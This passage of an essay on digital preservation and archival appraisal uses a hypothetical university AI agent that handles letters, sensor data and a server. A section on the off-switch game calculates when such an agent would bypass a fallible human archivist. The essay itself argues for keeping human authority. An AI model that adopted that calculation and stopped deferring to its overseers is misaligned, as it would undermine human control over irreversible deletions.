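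Representation information is itself data, and needs representation information of its own. The FITS standard may be a PDF file in English, which is useless to a reader without PDF software or without English. To stop this regress, OAIS has each archive name a designated community, the group of users who must be able to understand what it keeps. The archive then supplies whatever that group does not already know. Keitel and Mitcham (2023), in *Defining the Designated Community*, give the example of geographers, who would not need an archive to supply mapping software but would still need to be told whether a column of river heights is in metres.

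Under the CCSDS definitions, an archive chooses its designated community and may change it later. The draft of the current edition, CCSDS (2020), adds that the community must be able to understand the information without special resources, including "named individuals". So if one retired technician is the only person who can explain the sensor readings, the university has not preserved them in the OAIS sense, even if the technician is willing to help.

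The new edition also introduces preservation objectives, which are specific things a user should be able to do with the information. *OAIS version 3 draft updates* (Giaretta, Garrett and colleagues, 2019) explains that usability had always been central to the model, but its meaning needed to be clearer and easier to test. One example is processing an old dataset and comparing the results with those the archive got when the data arrived. Another is performing a work of art again and comparing the performance with a recording.

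OAIS defines "long term" as any period long enough for changes in technology, or in the designated community, to threaten the information. The period has no minimum length and no end date. Since software can become obsolete within a few years, a ten-year-old dataset may already need long-term care.

### Migration and emulation

When the software for a format is disappearing, a steward can change the object or imitate the old computer.

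Changing the object is called migration. OAIS also uses the word for copying a file to a new disk, but the difficult cases are conversions from one format to another. Some conversions are reversible. For example, text converted from ASCII to Unicode can be converted back, because each ASCII character has its own Unicode counterpart. Other conversions lose information. If the agent converts temperatures from whole degrees Fahrenheit to whole degrees Celsius, it records both 69°F (20.6°C) and 70°F (21.1°C) as 21°C, and nobody can tell from the new record which the original reading was.

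Small losses also add up. If each conversion damages 1% of the files unnoticed, and the collection needs a new format every ten years, only about 90% of the files (0.99¹⁰) will be undamaged after a century. The CCSDS draft warns that migrations can be slow and expensive, and can make information loss much more likely.

Emulation leaves the object unchanged and runs the original program on software that imitates the old computer. The rainfall spreadsheet would keep its formulas, and a reader could click on the average and find the mistake. But the emulator is a program too, and somebody has to update it for each new generation of computers and make sure it still runs every old program faithfully. According to the same draft, even small changes in hardware or software can stop a program from working, and an archive may not notice unless it keeps testing. The original program may also be proprietary,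 and readers in 2090 would have to learn to use a spreadsheet program from the 1990s.

According to Bettivia's *Mapping Significance of Video Games in OAIS*, early versions of OAIS treated migration as the default, but archivists have since become more willing to use emulation, especially for complex objects like games. The third edition of OAIS also describes a third option, in which the archive leaves the bits unchanged and adds representation information. The Venera photographs survived in roughly this way, as original data with calibration figures. This works well for a small picture but would work badly for a large program, because a reader would have to rebuild the program from its description.

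A steward can also convert files too early. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) rates the risk to individual file formats. In its *Digital Preservation Framework Updates, April* (2025), NARA lowered the rating of Rich Text Format 1.7 from moderate to low. An archive that had hurried to convert files in that format would have accepted the risks of conversion to escape a danger that NARA now considers smaller.

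### Significant properties and a circular argument

Whichever method it uses, the steward has to decide which features of the object to check afterwards. Archivists use the term "significant properties" for the features that must survive for a digital object to count as preserved. The most common definition, by Hedstrom and Lee in 2002, covers the properties that affect an object's "quality, usability, rendering, and behaviour", which excludes very little.

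Bettivia interviewed archivists who disagreed about what "significant properties" meant. A manager at a European national library connected the term with describing things in a catalogue, while an officer at a national archive took it to mean "just technical metadata". Staff of the National Library of Australia had tentatively concluded that significant properties were critical, but that the concept was more a hindrance than a starting point. Some of the people who wrote OAIS told Bettivia that they had deliberately avoided the debate, partly because there were so many incompatible definitions.

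They defined a narrower property instead, one that must survive an irreversible conversion but whose survival doesn't prove that the conversion worked. A report's word count could be such a property. If the original has 9,000 words and the converted copy has 8,700, something has gone wrong. If both have 9,000, the copy may still have lost its footnote numbers or italics.

For a steward that cannot judge worth, the idea of significant properties is circular. To keep an object for whatever it is worth, the steward must preserve the properties on which that worth depends. It can identify those properties only by knowing why somebody would want the object, which is what it cannot judge. The archival scholar Geoffrey Yeo, whom Bettivia quotes, considers choosing significant properties no less problematic than the debate about value, partly because different groups of users will consider different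 things significant.

The unread letters are an extreme case. Suppose the agent wants to save space by storing the scans in black and white. This would usually be safe for an ordinary English letter, since the colour of the ink rarely changes what the words mean, but in an unknown script red ink might mark a name or a number. Some compression methods also store a single picture for all the signs on a page that look nearly alike. If two signs differ only by a tiny hook, such a method can merge them and still leave the page looking sharp. The agent cannot tell whether a hook is meaningful or a slip of the pen until somebody deciphers the script, which may be impossible without the hooks.

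An agent needs to know which properties of an object are significant only when it is about to leave something out. It can copy a file bit for bit without a theory of worth. It also knows that some properties, such as the order of the signs in a letter, would matter to nearly anyone who wanted the letter at all.

### Keeping the original bits

One response is to keep the original bits beside every converted copy, which the CCSDS draft describes as the ideal. Readers use the copy, and if the agent misjudged which properties mattered, someone can go back to the original and make a better copy.

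If the agent keeps only the original and the latest conversion, and the conversions are no larger than the original, it needs at most twice the original's storage, no matter how many times it converts. The extra space is trivial for spreadsheets, but a petabyte of scans can require another petabyte. When money is short, people will be tempted to delete the version that nobody opens, which is usually the original.

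One of Bettivia's interviewees, a digital preservation consultant, would probably approve of this policy. She thought her field had spent too long on questions of significance when it had not yet mastered the simple job of storing bits. She wanted archives to do the minimum that would let them return to the harder questions later, which is good advice for a steward who cannot answer those questions.

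But several other interviewees, including some who wrote OAIS, pointed out that the bits are rarely enough, particularly over long periods. The bits contain only what somebody recorded, so keeping them will not recover a unit of measurement that nobody wrote down. The rule also has to be different for paper. The letters have no original bits, and a scan leaves out the watermark and the dents made by the pen, so keeping the original means keeping the paper.

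### Letting the designated community choose

Another response is to leave the choice to people who can make it. If the university names linguists as the designated community for the letters, they could tell the agent to keep the colours, scan finely enough to show the hooks, and record the order of the pages.

They would also have to set an unusual preservation objective. OAIS expects the designated community to understand the information, but nobody can read these letters. Under a strict reading of OAIS, the university would have failed to preserve them even if every page were in perfect condition. The linguists could ask for something more modest, such as being able to tell apart on the scan any two signs they can tell apart on the paper.

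But the archive picks its designated community, so it still judges worth indirectly, by deciding whose reasons for wanting the object will count. Keitel and Mitcham describe how differently archives make this choice. NARA's Electronic Records Archive names government agencies and its own staff. Historic Environment Scotland lists groups from its staff to schoolchildren. NASA's archive of space science data names people with a college-level scientific education or equivalent experience. It also gives data to the general public, but explicitly excludes them from its designated community, and its staff are not generally available to help people without that background.

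Keitel and Mitcham also report a complaint from librarians that naming a particular community conflicts with their professional and sometimes legal duty to serve broad populations. Defenders of the model can answer that a designated community sets a minimum and does not forbid anyone else to use the archive. Explaining every instrument to people who have never studied physics would take NASA a great deal of work. OAIS also allows a community to consist of several groups, or of the whole public, if the archive supplies the extra explanations.

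This answers the objection that naming a community excludes other people today, but not the worry that it will exclude people in the future. An archive with a small budget will collect the notes that its chosen community needs. If the letter writers' descendants later need something else, such as a list of the families who deposited the bundles, the people who could have written it may be dead by the time anyone asks. The CCSDS draft notes that choosing a broad community at the start can reduce this problem.

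In practice, the agent might find that the university has never named a designated community. In a quick poll at a Digital Preservation Coalition event in 2022, the vast majority of attendees had no definition of one. They were not a representative sample, but they were interested enough in designated communities to come and discuss them.

### Recording several communities' choices

An archive can also name different communities for different material. The State Archives of Baden-Württemberg mainly serve the general public, but intend their earthquake recordings only for historians and geologists who understand such data. The university could also record what several groups want from the same letters. Linguists might want the exact shapes of the signs, paper historians might want the watermarks, and the village that deposited the letters might want the bundles kept together.

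The agent can satisfy most of these wishes together by keeping more, but a few conflict. For example, flattening a folded letter gives the linguists a better scan but may destroy the creases that show how the writer sealed it. If the agent records who wanted what and which wish it followed, a later steward will at least know what the university gave up.

Each additional group makes the work more expensive, and no list can include a group that does not exist yet. The university should therefore not use the lists to define what it means to preserve the letters. It can use them to decide which copies to make, which notes to collect first and what to check after a conversion, while keeping the originals for everyone the lists have missed. A mistake in a list will then usually waste some effort without destroying anything. This avoids the circularity only while the university can afford to keep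 the originals, because after that somebody has to judge what they are worth.

### Properties outside the object

Some properties that people care about are in neither an object nor the software that runs it. Bettivia compared two sets of interviews to see how well the 2012 edition of the OAIS model could accommodate the properties people considered significant. For one set, 28 archivists, scholars and OAIS authors were interviewed in five countries. The other set came from an earlier project on preserving video games and included interviews with several creators of the *Carmen Sandiego* and *Civilization* series. Bettivia expected every property to fit somewhere in the model and was surprised by how many did not.

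The program code fits easily. So does a map for players of the 1985 *Carmen Sandiego* who have never heard of the USSR, since the map is representation information. One programmer's praise of *Doom* for graphics far ahead of their time is harder to fit. Being ahead of its time is a relation between *Doom* and other games, so nobody can see it by looking at *Doom* alone. An archive can record it as context, but only if it has enough of the other games to make the comparison.

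The social side of a game is the hardest part to preserve. People who worked on *Carmen Sandiego* remembered several children around one expensive school computer, with one at the keyboard and another looking things up in the encyclopedia that came with the game. Playing alone at home with a search engine is a different experience, even if every bit of the software is the same. When interviewers asked designers whether the original code would matter if a new program looked and behaved the same way, most cared more about the experience of playing. A steward that kept only the code might therefore keep what mattered least to the people who made the game.

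This evidence comes largely from people remembering their own work, and one developer admitted that it was hard to separate nostalgia from what was useful. Designers are also only one group of beneficiaries, and a historian of programming might want the original code because some of it was bad. But archivists who were not being interviewed about games raised similar concerns about software dependencies and users' experience, so the problem is probably not limited to games.

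Preservation objectives, which came after Bettivia's study, may help with part of this problem. An archive could test whether a new player can finish the first case in *Carmen Sandiego*. But the CCSDS draft calls for measurable objectives, and it is hard to measure whether somebody has understood what a classroom was like in 1985. Bettivia suggests keeping reviews, written accounts and videos of people playing, which would preserve evidence of the experience but not the experience itself.

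### Sensor data with missing notes

The university's sensor data have the opposite problem from the letters. The agent can read every number, but for some years it has no record of the units or calibration. Projects often leave such gaps. CCSDS explains that people concentrate on the hardware early in a project, that nobody budgets for documentation, and that teams may not collect information they don't need for their own first use of the data.

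The agent must keep the original bits here, but its most urgent job is to find the people who installed the sensors. It can easily keep the files for another fifty years, but it may have only ten years to question those people. Giaretta and colleagues advise archives to gather any available representation information when data arrive, because rediscovering it later will probably cost more.

If nobody remembers, the agent can look for old results. Suppose a laboratory published an average temperature of 11.3 °C for May 1998, and the raw readings for that month average 52.3. Converting from Fahrenheit gives (52.3 − 32) × 5/9 = 11.3, so the readings are probably in Fahrenheit and probably need no further correction. This check would miss some errors, such as swapped readings for two days in May, because the average would be the same.

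When an agent infers the missing units for a column of readings, it should record its conclusion and reasons in a separate note and leave the readings unchanged. If it overwrote them with Celsius values and had guessed the original unit wrong, later users might mistake its guess for a measurement. Readings without units can also be worth keeping, since a sudden jump at 4:12 in the morning may help somebody date a power failure even if nobody knows what the numbers measure.

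### A running server

The agent could copy the old server's whole disk, verify every bit and still lose what the university needs. If the payroll system depends on the server, it needs a reply from a particular network address at a particular time, and a copy in storage can't send one. Bettivia discusses a similar case, the Nintendo game *Duck Hunt*. Players shoot at the ducks with a light gun that works only with a cathode-ray television, so a perfect copy of the code is unplayable without both devices.

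The agent could better test whether the copy preserves the server by running the copied disk on an emulator, sending it duplicates of the requests that reach the real server, and comparing the replies. It would have to block the emulator's outgoing messages during the test, because otherwise the university might pay everyone twice. Matching replies would show only that the copy can do the jobs that came up during the test.

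The function can also survive without the files. If the university replaced the files with new software that answered every request correctly, the payroll clerk would lose nothing, but a historian of computing could no longer study the original system. The agent cannot tell from the disk which of them the university wants to serve. Until somebody tells it, the agent should copy the disk and leave the server running.

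## Whose judgement of worth the steward should rely on

The university's agent cannot tell from the server's disk whether to serve the payroll clerk or the historian of computing. A pointer to value refers the agent to the beneficiaries, but many of them are not yet born, and the living ones disagree. In practice, the agent has to rely on the judgement of some person or body. The choice of whom to rely on matters because, as LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, a system can perform almost perfectly and hide nothing, and still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of others.

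Archivists have disagreed for a century about whose judgement of worth to rely on. They call the decision about which records to keep and which to destroy "appraisal", and each of their best-known theories assigns it to a different judge.

### The body that made the records

Sir Hilary Jenkinson, who joined the Public Record Office in London in 1906, held that archivists should not appraise records at all. An office writes letters and minutes to get its work done, not to impress future historians, and for Jenkinson this is what makes them trustworthy as evidence. If someone later selects the records that look important, the collection partly reflects that person's opinions. According to *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002), Jenkinson also doubted that any amount of scholarship would let someone choose with certainty what future historians would need.

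The First World War had produced about as many records, by bulk, as the Public Record Office already held. Jenkinson left reducing them to the administrators who had made them. His "Golden Rule" was that an office should keep just enough papers, in good enough order, for a successor to carry on the work if an accident wiped out the whole staff. The archivist would then look after everything that arrived.

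This rule suits the old server fairly well. The university's IT staff can work out what a successor would need to run the payroll without having an opinion about history. The rule is less helpful for the letters because their writers are dead. Jenkinson's definition of archives includes the creator's "legitimate successors", which might include the village that deposited the letters, but the villagers cannot read them either.

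The main objection is that the people who made a record may have reasons to get rid of it. Cook (1997), in *What is Past is Prologue*, complains that Jenkinson's approach would allow a president like Richard Nixon to destroy any evidence that made him look bad. Nixon nearly did. A month after he resigned in 1974, he signed an agreement with the agency that then ran the US National Archives, under which it would destroy the White House tapes when he died or in September 1984, whichever came first. Congress passed a law that December to preserve the tapes.

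Jenkinson could reply that Nixon would have broken his rules, which allowed administrators to destroy records only for practical business reasons, not to avoid disgrace. But an archivist who may not judge records is badly placed to enforce that condition. Jenkinson himself worried that administrators might destroy too much or too little, or might write their records with posterity in mind. Cook finds no satisfactory solution to these problems in Jenkinson's work, and suggests that Jenkinson trusted British civil servants to be honourable.

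### The archivist, on behalf of researchers

When the US National Archives opened in 1934, it inherited about a million metres of federal records, and agencies were adding more than 60,000 metres a year. By 1943 they were adding 600,000. T. R. Schellenberg, who became the leading American theorist of appraisal, thought archivists had to choose which records to keep. Jenkinson, whom he called "an old fossil", called his ideas on selection "dangerous".

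Schellenberg distinguished a record's primary value, its usefulness to the office that made it, from its secondary value to everybody else. The office can judge the primary value, while the archivist judges the secondary value, which has two parts. Evidential value is what a record shows about how an agency was organised and what it did. Informational value is what it happens to show about people, places and events. For example, a memo setting up a rationing office has evidential value, while a family's application for extra coal may have informational value to a historian because it shows how cold their house was. The National Archives' *Federal Records Management* explains that US practice still divides the work in a similar way, with agencies judging business value and the archives judging archival value.

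Schellenberg (1956), in *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, describes a difficult appraisal. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, offered the archives more than 65,000 cubic feet of records from 1776 to 1900. The records had very little evidential value, but they covered the whole history of the country and probably contained useful information by accident. The archives had its own subject specialists review them first, then asked outside experts in military history, western history and public administration. Schellenberg wanted archivists to describe the records thoroughly before consulting anyone, so that the experts could spend their time judging the records' value. He also wanted archivists to moderate the experts' demands, since a scholar with a little ingenuity can find a plausible reason to keep almost anything.

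An AI agent could describe the university's letters by size, paper, handwriting and number of distinct signs, and then ask linguists and historians which bundles matter most.

Critics objected that this makes the archive depend on academic fashion. In the 1960s and 1970s a leading appraiser at the US National Archives advised colleagues that recent trends in historical writing were "of prime importance". The archivist Gerald Ham warned that archivists who worked this way would be no more than weathervanes. The German archivist Hans Booms found that historians on his review committees tended to rank the records most useful for their own research highest. Even a fair panel of experts cannot represent a discipline that does not yet exist. For example, a panel judging the Shang eclipse records in the 12th century BC could not have included a geophysicist.

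Schellenberg knew that his standards were inexact, and he thought complete consistency would be undesirable even if archivists could achieve it. If archives judge differently, one may preserve what another discards. This works well for common kinds of record, which many archives hold, but it does not help with the university's letters if they are the only ones in their script.

### The function that produced the records

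Terry Cook, who ran the appraisal of government records at the National Archives of Canada in the 1990s, thought both men had started in the wrong place. In his approach, macroappraisal, the archivist studies what an institution does before looking at its records. The archivist works out which functions matter most to society, then which offices carry them out, and then which of those offices' records to keep.

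The argument is partly about volume. According to Cook's *Building an Archives* (1996), each archivist in the mid-1980s had to appraise Canadian government paper records equivalent to about two million books every three years. That is about 3,000 books a day, assuming 220 working days a year. The other part of the argument is that nobody has to predict what researchers will want. Booms had argued that society's values should decide what archives keep. He first hoped to find these values in public opinion, but later decided to study the bodies that society sets up to meet its needs. Cook's method does something similar.

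Under the guidelines in Cook (2001), *Appraisal Methodology*, archivists check how much legislation governs a function, how many people and how much money it uses, how often it comes up in parliament or the courts, and how it affects the public. From this they form a hypothesis about where the best records are, and test it by spot-checking records. They look especially for differences between the official account and what happened, so that the archive does not preserve only the winning side's version.

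Appraising several institutions together can also prevent duplication. Four Canadian departments held records of home insulation programmes, and archivists who appraised each department separately would probably have taken in four sets instead of one. The archives could also approve destroying ordinary case files on pensions, unemployment insurance and family allowances because they kept tax records. Library and Archives Canada's *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records* says that the institution still uses an updated version of the method.

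Beaven (1999), an archivist who used this method, identified a serious gap in it. In *Macro-Appraisal*, he calls it a myth that important functions produce valuable records and unimportant ones do not. He says most archivists of government records have seen an agency's big functions turn out to be a "relative bust", while a minor office's files turned out to be "archival crown jewels". Schellenberg (1956) had already noticed one reason for this, writing in *Evidential Values* that the more important a matter is, the less likely it is that anyone documented it fully. People settle big questions over the telephone and put early plans in desk drawers, but they file routine forms with great care.

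Beaven thinks macroappraisal works best at the extremes. Archivists can safely assume that the Privy Council Office, which serves the Canadian cabinet, has important records, and that almost no ordinary financial records are important. On that basis the archives authorised the destruction of at least a tenth of the government's records. Beaven admits that this sounds radical, but says that archivists had been making similar decisions for fifty years without protest from any potential user. The lack of protest is weak evidence, because people seldom know about a file destroyed before they could ask for it. Archivists had also examined such records for decades and rarely found anything of value, which is more reassuring.

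Macroappraisal also relies on the archivist's judgement. Critics whom Tschan cites point out that calling a function important is itself a value judgement, made about the function instead of the record. For the university's sensor data, judging the function is a good place to start. If the sensors were there to monitor the climate over decades, the function is clearly important, and the agent should work hard to find the missing units. This doesn't help with the letters, because nobody knows what the writers were doing. Cook accepts that archivists dealing with medieval documents often have to work from the record to its context instead.

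### Language models as appraisers

An AI model could apply any of these theories, and it matters which one a trial is testing. When Te Papa's staff had a model sort records into legal classes, the people who wrote the schedules had already decided what was worth keeping, so the model did not have to. If the museum had processed all 32,000 records at the same 75% success rate, about 8,000 matches would have been unsuccessful, and the staff could not have found most of them by searching for obvious nonsense.

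This is useful evidence of how well a model can apply someone else's judgement, but it only weakly supports any conclusion about whether the model should replace that person as the judge.

Models weaken Cook's argument from volume. At the olmOCR toolkit's rate, converting two million 300-page books to text would cost about 106,000 dollars. Having a model read the text would add to that, and older handwriting costs more, but an archive no longer has to skip an office's files just because nobody has time to open them. An agent could use macroappraisal to decide where people should look first, and then search the files of minor offices for anything surprising. Mistakes in that search would do little harm as long as the archive used it only to find extra things to keep.

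A model that predicts what researchers will want is riskier, because many archives may use the same one. Suppose 50 archives each hold the same kind of record, and each has a 90% chance of discarding it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 discard it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If they all follow one model with a 90% chance of rejecting it, the chance is 90%. Human archivists read the same textbooks and attend the same conferences, so they are not fully independent, and their real figure is somewhere in between. Buying models from several suppliers may not restore the variety that Schellenberg wanted, because *The One-Word Census* found that even different models tend to give the same answers.

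### Sealed deposits

A steward can also keep things without inspecting them. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 in the Norwegian Arctic, holds backup copies of seeds from genebanks around the world. Each genebank sends its seeds in sealed boxes and still owns them. The vault's staff do not open the boxes, and only the genebank that deposited a box can take it back.

In 2015 an agricultural research centre became the first depositor to withdraw seeds from the Svalbard vault, because the Syrian war had cut it off from its main collection near Aleppo. It used the seeds to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent new seeds back to Svalbard. The vault's staff did not have to decide which varieties of wheat or lentil were important.

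The genebanks that deposit seeds in the vault choose what to send. They also keep their own samples and test whether these still sprout, so that they know when to send replacements. The vault's keepers don't need to judge what the seeds are worth because the depositors do it for them, much as Jenkinson's administrators were supposed to do for his archivists.

A digital steward can do the same with an encrypted file, copying it and running fixity checks without the key. But it cannot convert the file to a new format, notice that a column has no units, or show a page to a linguist. If the depositor closes down and the key disappears, nobody will be able to use the copies, even if they are perfect. The method therefore works best for backups whose owners are still active. It would be a poor way to keep the only copies of the letters, though a sealed second copy in another country would be sensible.

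### The trustee's duty to be impartial

Using a sealed box or a panel of experts leaves open what the steward owes to people who cannot yet speak. Trust law has dealt with a version of this problem for centuries. Suppose a man leaves money in trust, with the income going to his widow for life and the capital to his grandchildren when she dies. A trustee who buys assets that pay a high income but lose their value helps the widow at the grandchildren's expense. Buying shares that grow but pay no dividends does the opposite. In general, English and American law require the trustee to be impartial between them. The trustee need not give them equal amounts, and the man's will can favour one side, but the trustee may not neglect the grandchildren merely because only the widow gets in touch.

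Trust law also limits what the living can agree to. In England, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the property in a trust can end the trust and divide the property. They cannot do this by themselves if someone not yet born may be entitled to a share, though a court can consent on that person's behalf. An archive could adopt a similar rule for the letters. Even if every living villager, linguist and university official wanted to burn them, the decision would not be unanimous without later readers, and somebody with no stake in it should have to speak for those readers.

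The comparison is limited because the grandchildren want money, so a court can usually tell whether a proposal would leave them better off. Nobody can calculate this for a reader in 2090 who may want the letters for a reason that nobody has thought of. Many archives are also not legal trusts, and their rules may let them dispose of things freely. The duty of impartiality specifies whose interests the agent must consider, but not how to work out what those people want.

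### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed a simple case in which an uncertain agent has good reason to let a person overrule it. In their off-switch game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Only the person knows how good the action is for them.

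Suppose the university's agent finds a folder of scans that it thinks is 80% likely to be a duplicate. If the folder is a duplicate, deleting it saves storage worth 10 units. If it contains a better set of scans, deleting it loses 20 units. Deleting it at once has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and doing nothing has an expected utility of 0. If the agent first asks an archivist who knows the answer, she allows the deletion if the folder is a duplicate and stops it otherwise, so asking has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

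The general result is that asking is never worse than the better of the other two options:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where U is the utility of the action and 0 is the utility of switching off. The person keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. The agent gains from this only if it is uncertain whether the action is good, so a designer who wants an agent to accept correction has a reason to leave it uncertain about worth.

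The result assumes, among other things, that the archivist does not make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking scores 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e. If she is wrong more than a third of the time, the agent does better by deleting the folder without asking. The same is true if asking lowers the score by more than 4 units, for instance because she has 10,000 other questions to answer.

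As an agent becomes more confident in its own judgement, it will tolerate fewer mistakes from the archivist. If it studies the folder and becomes 99% sure that the folder is a duplicate, deleting it now scores 9.7, while asking scores 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the archivist's error rate. The agent will therefore bypass an archivist who is wrong more than about 2% of the time. This is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified. But if its world model leaves out the reason the scans matter, it may become very confident and stop asking when it most needs to.

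The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. For the unread letters, the relevant worth is what they will mean to later readers, and the archivist may do no better than a coin toss at predicting that. With e = 0.5, asking scores only 2, so the agent would decide for itself. (An agent that scored well whenever she said yes would have the further problem of wanting to manipulate her.)

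The university should therefore not let the agent's obedience depend entirely on this calculation. It has given the archivist authority over the collection, and she keeps that authority even when she is uncertain. The agent should also treat an order to stop differently from an order to delete. If the archivist wrongly stops a deletion, the university pays for some storage and can delete the folder next year, but if she wrongly orders one, it may lose the scans for good. So the agent can let almost anyone halt a deletion, including a junior clerk or a worried reader, but should accept orders to delete from very few people. But an agent that halts halfway through moving files off a failing disk may lose them, so the university should decide in advance what the agent does when someone stops it.

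### What an object's survival shows

The agent can also learn from what people have already done. Rohin Shah and co-authors proposed a way to do this in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In their example, a robot enters a room where somebody has been living and finds a fragile vase unbroken in the middle of the floor. The person must have walked around it many times, which suggests that she does not want it broken, although nobody has told the robot so.

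The method considers many possible sets of preferences. For each one, it works out how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the room in its present state, adding up all the ways she could have behaved beforehand. By Bayes' rule,

P(preferences | state) ∝ P(state | preferences) × P(preferences)

In one of the small simulated worlds used to test the method, the vase stood far from any route the person would want to take. The method learned almost nothing from the unbroken vase there, because someone who did not care about the vase would also have left it intact.

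The same reasoning applies to an archive. Suppose the agent thinks it 50% likely that earlier keepers cared about the letters. The building has had several clear-outs, and the agent estimates that things people cared about had a 90% chance of surviving them, compared with 30% for everything else. Since the letters survived, the probability that someone cared about them rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. Now suppose nobody has ever cleared out the building, so everything had a 90% chance of surviving. The probability then stays at 50%, because the letters were equally likely to survive whether or not anyone cared about them.

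Jenkinson thought this kind of inertia was common. He wrote that records often survive by "pure chance" after a "cocoon stage" of neglect, and that people only recognise their value for research later. Loss can be accidental too. German bombs destroyed 60% of Britain's First World War records, regardless of their worth. And if Schellenberg was right that offices file routine forms more carefully than important plans, an agent that judges worth by how well people looked after things will favour the forms over the plans.

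To tell care from inertia, the agent can ask what would have happened to the object if everyone had ignored it. Paper can last for centuries in a dry attic, so an old letter in an attic says little. Data from 1975 on a disk made in 2026 must have been copied several times, which looks like stronger evidence. But if the IT department copied everything on the old disks each time, it was not choosing those data in particular. Mended pages, new boxes, and a villager's account of carrying the letters out of a burning house are better signs that somebody cared about these objects and not others. (How often people open a file is a weaker sign, for reasons that apply to all such measures.)

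Even strong evidence of care shows only what earlier keepers wanted. They may have kept a contract because it was legally binding, but it may have expired in 1950. Although such evidence is a reason to protect an object, its absence is a poor reason to destroy it. For example, nobody was looking after the Venera 9 data for the sake of the pictures that Don Mitchell later made from it.

### Orders to delete

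These ideas lead to different answers when somebody tells the agent to destroy something. Suppose it receives a message asking it to delete all the scans of the letters and burn the originals.

If the message comes from the village that deposited the letters, the agent should first find the deposit agreement. If the village only lent the letters, it can take them back, just as a genebank can withdraw its seeds from Svalbard. The agent can then offer to return the letters and hand over the scans, which would respect the village's rights without the university destroying anything. If the village gave the letters away, it probably no longer has the authority to order their destruction. Its wishes are still important evidence, so the agent should ask for its reasons. An elder may have realised that the letters contain secrets about living families, for example, and closing them to readers for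 fifty years might meet that concern. The agent should also find out whether the message comes from the whole village or from one side in a quarrel.

The message may instead come from an impostor, and theories of appraisal don't help the agent work out who sent it. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the sender is genuine. Obeying a genuine order gains 10 units, and obeying a false one loses 100. If the agent obeys at once, its expected score is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If it first makes a phone call that reveals the truth but lowers the score by 0.1, its expected score is 9.5 − 0.1 = 9.4. It should call a phone number it already has, because an impostor may have supplied the one in the message. Requiring a second person's approval or delaying the deletion would also help.

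An order from a genuine principal can be harder to deal with. Suppose the university's finance director tells the agent to wipe the old server's logs, a week after auditors asked about missing money. The director normally has the authority to order this, but the agent cannot see what the director is doing. This reverses the worry in most discussions of AI alignment, including LaCroix's, that people cannot see what the system is doing. Under the off-switch game's assumptions, the agent should trust the director, who knows far more about the logs than it does. But the director may want to delete them because they matter to somebody else, so the order is itself evidence that they are worth keeping.

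The agent may be wrong about the director, but it does not need to decide whether anyone is guilty. It can leave the logs in place, tell the director that it has done so, and refer the request to the university's lawyers or auditors. An honest director should be glad of the delay, because destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime in the United States.

A deletion schedule makes such cases easier to recognise. If the university decided in 2020 to delete all server logs after six years, it decided before anyone knew what the logs of 2026 would show. Jenkinson valued records because nobody had made them with a historian in mind, and a schedule gives their destruction some of the same impartiality. The agent can follow the schedule without asking about motives, unless an investigation or lawsuit requires it to keep the logs longer. An order to delete particular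 logs early should need a second approval from someone outside the director's department.

Finally, the order may come from someone with a legal right to have information about them erased. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for example if it no longer needs the data or collected them unlawfully. However, the organisation can keep data that the law requires it to hold, or data for archiving in the public interest or historical research if erasing them would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. The regulation does not cover dead people's data, so the writers' descendants could not use it to erase the letters just because their ancestors wrote them. A former employee whose salary and home address are on the old server would have a much better case.

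The agent should pass such a request to the university's data protection officer promptly, since the university normally has one month to respond. If an exception applies, the university can refuse and explain why. If none does, the agent should delete the data, even if it expects a historian to miss them. The historian's interest is real, but legislators already weighed it when they wrote the exceptions, and a steward that kept looking for reasons to keep the file would be substituting its own judgement for theirs. The agent also has to erase the backup copies and should record the deletion without repeating the address.

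## When destruction cannot be undone

A university can reverse a mistaken decision to keep a box of papers, but not a mistaken decision to burn it. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the same difference in wild land that people could develop now or later but never restore. If people will learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, because they can still act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

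A small case shows where the extra value comes from. Suppose it costs 1 unit a year to store an item for two years, and there is a 10% chance that it will prove to be worth 15 if the agent still has it in the second year. Discarding it now scores 0. Committing now to keep it for both years scores

0.1 × 15 − 2 = −0.5

so an agent that considered only these two plans would discard it. But the agent could also keep the item for one year, find out what it is worth, and pay for the second year only if it is valuable. That scores

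−1 + 0.1 × (15 − 1) = 0.4

which is better than either. The flexible plan beats the commitment by 0.9, because in 90% of cases the agent saves the second year's storage.

Economists have names for both the 0.9 and the 0.4, but the names vary. Under the definitions in *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), the quasi-option value is 0.9, the value of learning for someone who keeps the item for now. The 0.4 is the Dixit-Pindyck option value, named after two economists who studied business investment. It is the value of the best plan that allows waiting minus the value of the best plan that doesn't, which here is to discard the item and score 0. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses this second definition for quasi-option value, which would be 0.4 here. Under either definition, the better choice is to keep the item for a year.

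It is unclear how large quasi-option value usually is, and the OECD found few attempts to measure it. In a study of Costa Rican forests, quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing early came to more than 75% of what people would pay for a cleaner lake.

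### Whether the agent may ever discard anything

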